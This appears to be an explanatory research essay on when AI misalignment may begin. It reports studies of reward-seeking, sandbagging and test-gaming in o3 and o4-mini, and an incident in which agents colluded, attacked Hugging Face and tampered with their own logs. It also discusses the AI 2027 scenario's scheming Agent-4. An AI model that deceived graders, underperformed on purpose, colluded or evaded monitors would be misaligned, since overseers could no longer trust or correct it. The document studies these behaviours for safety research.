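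The team also tested whether more RL would undo safety training, and found that it weakened the training somewhat but did not come close to reversing it. Safety training had reduced o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 8.7% to 0.3%. The team then gave the model ordinary RL on coding, using more than 100 times the compute of the safety training, and the rate rose to 0.8%. The share of cases in which the model cited its rules against deception fell from 82% to 66%.

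### Reward-seeking in o3

A model can think about its grader without caring what the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured how far such beliefs change what a model does. They took a checkpoint and trained two copies of it on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style and OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the measure is

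grader gap = share using the style when graders reward it − share using it when graders reward the opposite

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points. If both copies sided with OpenAI's leaders, the gap would be negative.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as RL went on, while the equivalent gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, stayed small. They also replaced coding style with a choice between admitting failure and completing a task dishonestly. Beliefs about what graders rewarded had little effect on the early checkpoint's honesty but a large effect on the late one's. To check the method, they tried it on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks. That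 model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test. The prompt asks for one kind of number, while a stray-looking note offers a reward for another. The late checkpoint followed the note more often than the early one did. It sometimes did so even when the prompt warned that a person would read its reasoning, a warning it dismissed as a bluff. It ignored the note when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it wasn't just following any hint it found.

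The released o3 followed the note less often, but its later training hadn't removed the underlying habit everywhere. On a test that tempts the model to falsify safety records, metagaming fell from 55% to 3% of attempts and misaligned actions fell from 95% to under 1%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62% to 58%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model behaved better on the first test for good reasons or had stopped writing down its calculations.

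### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a security test that asked them to break into programs using one specified flaw, which was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Most came from an internal OpenAI model that the researchers describe as highly persistent.

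They had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that would score their work, and this was the main motive for around 60. For another 30 or so, the main motive was to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Højmark and colleagues' copies also acted on a mistaken belief about the grader.

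The agents' treatment of one another is harder to explain as reward-seeking, because some helped other agents when a model that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to. The classifier found an interest in helping other agents in 21 of the 100. Some agents risked ruining their own attempts by running experiments to collect information for the rest. Others arranged to send information that would arrive only after their own runs had ended, and noted that they would gain nothing from it.

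Two facts make this weaker evidence of a beyond-episode goal. Many of the volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of a good score, so they gave up little by helping. A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. If that training rewarded the group's result, helping another agent was a way to earn reward, and the episode in Carlsmith's sense included the other agents' work.

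Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a person. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions, though they wrote about fooling the scorer and very rarely about hiding from people. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and their remit didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If using the boards raised their scores, training would have reinforced it. METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular RL runs cause such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

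In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gives her personal view that the incident was far more severe than any earlier public case of misalignment. She thinks another jump of this size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. But she writes that these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to pursue a long-term plan. She worries less about such a plan behind this attack than about what similar agents might do next.

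### Release decisions and risk ratings

OpenAI later withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which Zvi called "insufficiently aligned" in a headline. OpenAI based that decision on the model's behaviour, which either reward-seeking or a longer-range goal could have caused.

Anthropic still rates the risk from misalignment as very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, although Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* notes that the company rates the risk higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also rated Claude Sonnet 5 as very low risk, but higher than earlier Sonnet models. Such a rating can rise because a model is more capable, even if its goals haven't changed.

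### Long-range goals or reward within the episode

Reward-seeking within the episode explains most of these results, though habit may also explain some of the behaviour. A commenter on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* suggests that the model does what worked in capabilities training, then rationalises this as what the developers wanted.

Commenters on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagree about whether o3's behaviour rules out scheming. One argues that a schemer would not reveal itself by taking such obvious bait for so little gain. A researcher who had studied the model replies that "we can't tell what it is". At that stage, training had put little pressure on the model to look well behaved, and it could reasonably expect being caught not to lead to retraining that changed its goals. A model might also begin to seek reward for the sake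 of a long-range goal and later do so automatically, without the goal ever appearing in its reasoning. The same researcher still doubts that this model was covertly pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks.

Two of OpenAI's tests are more informative because the model can gain something after the episode. In one, the model fills in a survey that determines what powers it will have in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the powers if the answers seem too power-seeking. The late checkpoint falsified the copy about as often as the early one, so the additional RL made no clear difference. In the other, the model learns that a high score will prevent its deployment. Deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% of attempts at the end of capabilities training to 10.8% in the released o3, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya think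 concern about the consequences for deployment was at least part of the reason. This is the o3 result that looks most like pursuit of a beyond-episode goal, but the increase came after capabilities training, so that training can't have caused it directly.

The case for long-range goals is therefore weak, but the first condition for scheming, situational awareness, is increasingly met.

### The missing experiment

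Hobbhahn expects longer tasks to make the problem worse. In his late 2025 talk, he guessed that companies were training models on tasks of about one to three hours, perhaps five. On tasks that last days or weeks, money, computing power and not being switched off become more useful as intermediate steps. He thinks a model may come to want these things in general if they help on many different tasks. He did not say how long tasks would have to be for this to happen, and he called for experiments that change one feature of training at a time.

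To isolate the effect of episode length, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, divided into the same stages, with a grade for each stage. For one copy, the developer would add up the grades and apply the total to everything the model did. For the other, each grade would apply only to the stage that earned it. Both copies would use the same graders and the same amount of compute. The share of faulty graders would have to match because Hobbhahn suspects that environments which reward cheating are a major cause of this behaviour.

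The developer would then measure test awareness and the grader gap in both copies, and offer each a benefit after the whole task had ended in exchange for some of its score. If only the copy with the longer reward accepted, that would support Carlsmith's suspicion that long episodes foster beyond-episode goals. If that copy planned further ahead but never past the end of the task, that would favor Shah's view. If the copies behaved alike, the amount of RL or the quality of the graders would probably matter more than episode length.

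Højmark and colleagues come close to this experiment, since they applied one measure of motives throughout an RL run. But they varied the amount of RL, not the length of the episodes, and the two can change together, as they did in DeepSeek-R1's training. So a larger grader gap at a late checkpoint could reflect more RL, longer episodes or both.

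## Where scenario forecasts place the onset of misalignment

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which an AI system begins to work against its developer in September 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. They used forecasting models to estimate when the system would gain its abilities but had no such model for its goals, so the September date for scheming is a guess that rests on a more careful forecast of capability.

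### The four models in the scenario

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain writes a specification of how its models should behave and trains each one to follow it.

| Model | Date | Training | Task length | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | late 2025 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, aimed at AI research | bad at even simple long tasks | flatters researchers, lies in a few staged tests |
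| Agent-2 | January 2027 | almost continuous RL on games, code and research | people record themselves doing long tasks for it to learn from | mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | new forms of memory and reasoning, research tasks for large teams of copies | can do weeks of work, but trained mostly on much shorter tasks | misaligned, but not plotting |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | much more RL, with large teams of copies | long projects, length not stated | schemes against OpenBrain |

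Agent-2 never really finishes training, because OpenBrain updates its weights every day with data the previous day's version produced. Agent-3 can also reason in large vectors that it passes back to itself, which people can't read the way they can read written reasoning. By then AI has automated coding, so OpenBrain can quickly build environments for skills that are harder to teach. In one environment, a thousand copies share a few hundred processors and must make research progress together, with higher scores for more impressive results.

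In AI 2027, Agent-3 still isn't plotting against anyone, but it flatters its users, hides failures and, before its honesty training, sometimes invents data. Training reduces these incidents, though OpenBrain can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3. Individual instances of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, since that happens all the time in their work, but as a group they want to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid losing power. They deliberately do poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose them, and they plan to make the next model, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

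Agent-4 is a schemer by Carlsmith's definition, although its goal beyond the episode belongs to the copies collectively more than to any one of them. Agent-3 is closer to a reward-seeking model. AI 2027 describes it as arguably already making its behaviour look good to its trainers while knowingly disregarding what they want, but it has no long-term plan. A forecaster could therefore date the onset of misalignment to April 2027, when OpenBrain tries and partly fails to align Agent-3, or to September, with Agent-4.

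In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain catches Agent-4 scheming. Adding random noise to copies of the model improves their work on some alignment tasks, which suggests that they had been deliberately underperforming, and probes of its internal activity find thoughts about deception when it has no reason to think about deception. OpenBrain's ordinary tests find nothing, because they are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work and Agent-4 recognises them. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that such scheming could very plausibly go uncaught. If that is right, a real company might not learn when misalignment began until later, if at all.

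### The training they hold responsible

In the scenario, agency training causes the misalignment. Kokotajlo (2025) uses this term in *AI Goals Forecast* for a lot of RL on tasks where the model works by itself for a fairly long time, such as 30 minutes or more. He considers the RL behind o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 an early, small version of this.

In his account, pretraining produces a model that can imitate many kinds of writer. The developer then trains it to act as one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this works at first. Agency training gradually changes the character because it rewards finishing tasks. The model might come to treat a convenient phrase as not really a lie, or to put being helpful above being honest.

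The same training also gives the model new goals. Suppose it learns to collect resources because they help it serve users. At first it reasons through this connection each time, but the reasoning takes computation and sometimes gets in the way. Training gradually removes it, and the model ends up collecting resources for their own sake. This account is more specific than Carlsmith's worry about long episodes, and it doesn't require the model to think about the distant future until late in the process.

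The scenario doesn't require very long training episodes. Agent-3 can work alone for weeks, but only a tiny portion of its training data consists of week-long tasks. Kokotajlo expects the rest of that ability to come from training on many varied tasks. His view differs from Shah's, in which the length of the training period limits how far ahead a model's goals reach.

The token limit in *Arctic-SWE* allows roughly half an hour of agent work, so published training may already count as agency training by this definition. But Kokotajlo uses 30 minutes only to illustrate the kind of task he means, and he doesn't claim that goals begin to change at that length.

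Agent-4 differs from Agent-3 mostly in having more and better post-training, with new environments and algorithms that learn more from each example. Oversight also gets worse, because Agent-3 has to supervise a model much more capable than itself. Since both changes happen together, the scenario doesn't show whether more training alone would be enough to produce a schemer.

AI 2027 also leaves open how long Agent-4's training tasks are, but judging by its other numbers, they could be very long in human terms. The model takes about three weeks to train. If that run had 126 steps, as Du and colleagues' did, and each step waited for its episodes to finish, an episode could last about four hours. Agent-4 later thinks about 50 times as fast as a person, and at that speed four hours would cover 200 hours of human thinking, more than a working month. Even if Shah is right that no company will train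 on periods longer than a month, within that limit a model that fast could practise many projects that would each take a person a month.

OpenAI and Apollo Research tested part of this mechanism by giving a safety-trained o4-mini much more RL on coding. The extra RL weakened some of the intended behaviour, but far less than in the scenario. However, the training was very different from Agent-4's, and the model may have behaved better because it recognised the tests.

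### Other scenarios and their dates

Few scenarios are as precise about the onset of misalignment. Some describe its cause without giving a year, while others are about how fast AI improves or what governments should do.

Kokotajlo compares his training setup to the one in Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay on Cold Takes, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. Cotra considered a model that learns a wide variety of difficult tasks through RL on human feedback and other measures of performance. She thought racing ahead with this method would probably lead to an AI takeover "eventually". Because "eventually" sets no date, her argument is hard to refute by any particular year, but developers also can't use it to predict when the danger starts.

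*The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, describes five futures ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. In "The Plateau", a shortage of data limits progress around 2026, and agents learn to fool the automated systems that check their work instead of mastering the tasks. CFG connects this cheating with slow progress, but real agents have learned to cheat without a plateau.

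Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later wrote a slower scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Romeo, 2025). It describes the course of events he considered most likely, though he spent only three Sundays on it and no longer endorses every detail. In one ending, China's leaders control a superintelligence that does what they want, so the danger comes from their choices rather than from the AI turning against its developers.

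| Scenario | Training scale-up | Onset | Gap | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, Agent-3 | almost continuous RL from January 2027 | April 2027, misaligned but not scheming | 3 months | agency training distorts the intended character |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-4 | the same, then heavier training | September 2027, scheming | 8 months | more agency training and weaker oversight |
| Cold Takes | RL on many difficult tasks | "eventually" | no figure | RL on human feedback and other scores |
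| CFG, "The Plateau" | a shortage of data limits progress | around 2026, cheating only | no figure | automated checkers that agents can fool |
| Romeo, ending led by China | takeoff around 2032 | none in this ending | none | the superintelligence is aligned |

The gaps of three and eight months start in January 2027, when Agent-2's continuous training appears in the scenario. If they were counted from Agent-1 instead, they would be well over a year.

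The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, also published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario that opens in early 2027 with three leading American companies in the AI race. If the companies train their models differently, misalignment could begin at one long before another, so a single date for the whole industry may be misleading.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the organisation called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that the plan is a proposal and not a prediction, so 2040 shouldn't be read as a new date for the onset of misalignment.

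### How AI 2027 has fared

A self-assessment of the scenario against events put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate that was later raised to about 75%. The overall figure combines things that have moved at very different speeds.

Revenue is ahead of the scenario, but training compute is behind it. The scenario gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue for 2026, and Anthropic took in about that much between April and October alone. In the scenario, OpenBrain has already trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025. If the largest real runs grew fourfold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, they would have reached that level around September 2026 and would reach Agent-1's 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year later, nearly two years behind schedule.

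The contribution of AI to AI research may be close to schedule. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with about 80% of the acceleration due to the company's own use of AI, implies that this use alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one. The scenario assumes that half of normal progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute, and that AI speeds up only the first half. If m is how much faster algorithms improve with AI's help, then

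(m + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.8, so m = 2.6

In the scenario, the latest Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic progress and Agent-2 triples it in January 2027, so an m of 2.6 in late 2026 would be about on schedule. But METR's range is wide, and at its low end, a 1.3-fold speed-up, m falls to about 1.5, the scenario's figure for early 2026. m would also be lower if Naam is right that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

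Some of the people who wrote the scenario expected a slower pace than it depicts. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explain that 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task at an AI company faster and more cheaply than its best engineer, was 2030. In July 2025 the authors announced changes to their model that moved its median for that milestone a year and a half later.

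### What a slower pace does to the date

April 2025 to September 2027 is 29 months. At 75% of the scenario's pace,

29 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 39 months

which moves Agent-4's scheming to July 2028.

| Event | Scenario | At 75% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 automates coding | March 2027 | November 2027 | March 2028 |
| Agent-4 schemes | September 2027 | July 2028 | January 2029 |

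This assumes a constant pace, an assumption not built into the scenario. By November 2026, 19 months after publication, a real world moving at 75% of the scenario's pace would have reached about June 2026 in the story. If progress then matched the scenario's pace, the delay would stay at about five months, and Agent-4's equivalent would arrive in February 2028.

The later stages add much more uncertainty. AI 2027 estimates that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes. The six-month gap between automated coding and Agent-4 could therefore last from about five weeks to two and a half years. Counting from November 2027, the onset could fall between about December 2027 and May 2030, so the difference between 65% and 75% matters less than it first appears.

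Even if these capability dates were right, the date of misalignment might move by a different amount. If progress slowed because companies ran short of compute for RL, misalignment would probably be delayed about as much as capabilities, since companies would also do less of the training that causes misalignment in the scenario. But if automated research turned out to be less useful than expected, a company might do more RL to reach the same level of ability. Its models would then have had more agency training at each level, and their goals might go wrong while they were less capable.

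However, the effect might be small. Kokotajlo suspects that goals change roughly with the logarithm of training, so the first 10% of a run changes them much more than the remaining 90%. If so, doubling a long run would change goals only about 30% as much as extending it tenfold. The important changes would happen early, perhaps long before a model was capable enough to act on them, and slower progress would mainly lengthen the time between acquiring a bad goal and scheming to achieve it.

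A delay also gives people more time to check the models. When progress is fastest in the scenario, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, and its safety team can't keep up. The scenario also depends on models' reasoning becoming unreadable by about April 2027. AI 2027 acknowledges that if models still reason in mostly faithful English when they automate AI research, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story becomes considerably more hopeful. A company that reached Agent-4's level two years later, with a model whose reasoning was still readable, might avoid Agent-4's scheming altogether.

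Bad behaviour has appeared earlier than in the scenario, even though overall progress has been slower. In the scenario, organisations made of Agent-2 copies still don't work very well in early 2027. Yet hundreds of real agents worked together in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Their motives resemble Agent-3's more than Agent-4's, but they acted about nine months before Agent-3's misalignment appears in the scenario. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, much as OpenBrain trains Agent-3, so the kind of training may have mattered more than the general level of ability.

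### Slower forecasts and capable agents that don't scheme

Many forecasters expect all of this to take decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median estimate of an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of its expert panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median year is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, is 2047.

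These dates depend on a very demanding definition, under which the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Agent-4 is dangerous because it excels at AI research and runs its company's computer security, but it might still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher. A panel member could therefore expect general intelligence in 2050 and a scheming research agent in the 2030s without contradiction. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

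The panel's dates still weaken the case for a 2027 onset. If models remain patchy for decades, with weaknesses that people can exploit, they may be unable to sustain a long deception even if they have a reason to try. Agent-4's plan requires it to mislead its monitors every day and to work out how to align Agent-5 to itself.

Others, such as Shah, accept fast progress but doubt that it leads to scheming. If they are right, an AI with Agent-4's abilities could appear in 2028 without scheming, and there would be no onset to forecast. The more hopeful alternative ending of *AI 2027* doesn't represent this view, because it branches off after Agent-4 has started to scheme. Humans keep control in that ending because OpenBrain slows down.

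### Stipulated dates

None of these scenarios derives the onset of misalignment from a threshold in training. According to the research pages of *AI 2027*, the date for the superhuman coder comes from a model built on METR's task horizons. A second model estimates how long each step from there to superintelligence would take people, and then how much AI would speed it up. *AI 2027* covers goals in a separate supplement, which gives no quantity of RL, episode length or share of compute at which scheming begins.

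An earlier version of that supplement, *What goals will AIs have?* (Kokotajlo, 2025), does assume a vast amount of outcome-based RL on short, medium and long tasks, but it doesn't specify how much less would have been safe. Agent-4 schemes in September 2027 because that is when the capability models project a superhuman researcher, and the authors judged that an AI at that level would scheme.

They disagreed considerably about the goals. In Kokotajlo's supplement, three of them estimated the chance that each kind of goal would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. The figures can add up to more than 100% because a model may have several goals.

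| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Seeking reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Stand-ins for reward, or generally useful aims such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Kokotajlo considered reward-seeking ten times as likely as Larsen did, although both imagined the same training. Lifland said in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the group had forced itself to choose one specific goal for the story and gave it perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. An equally careful group could have chosen another goal and written a story in which Agent-4 never schemes.

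More precise figures for RL would not have settled the disagreement. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* points out that a model that seeks reward, one with a collection of habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in ways that RL favours. A forecaster could know exactly how much RL a company would do in 2028 and still not know which of these models it would produce. To predict when misalignment would begin, the forecaster would also need evidence of how models' goals change as training increases, which would require a way to measure those goals.
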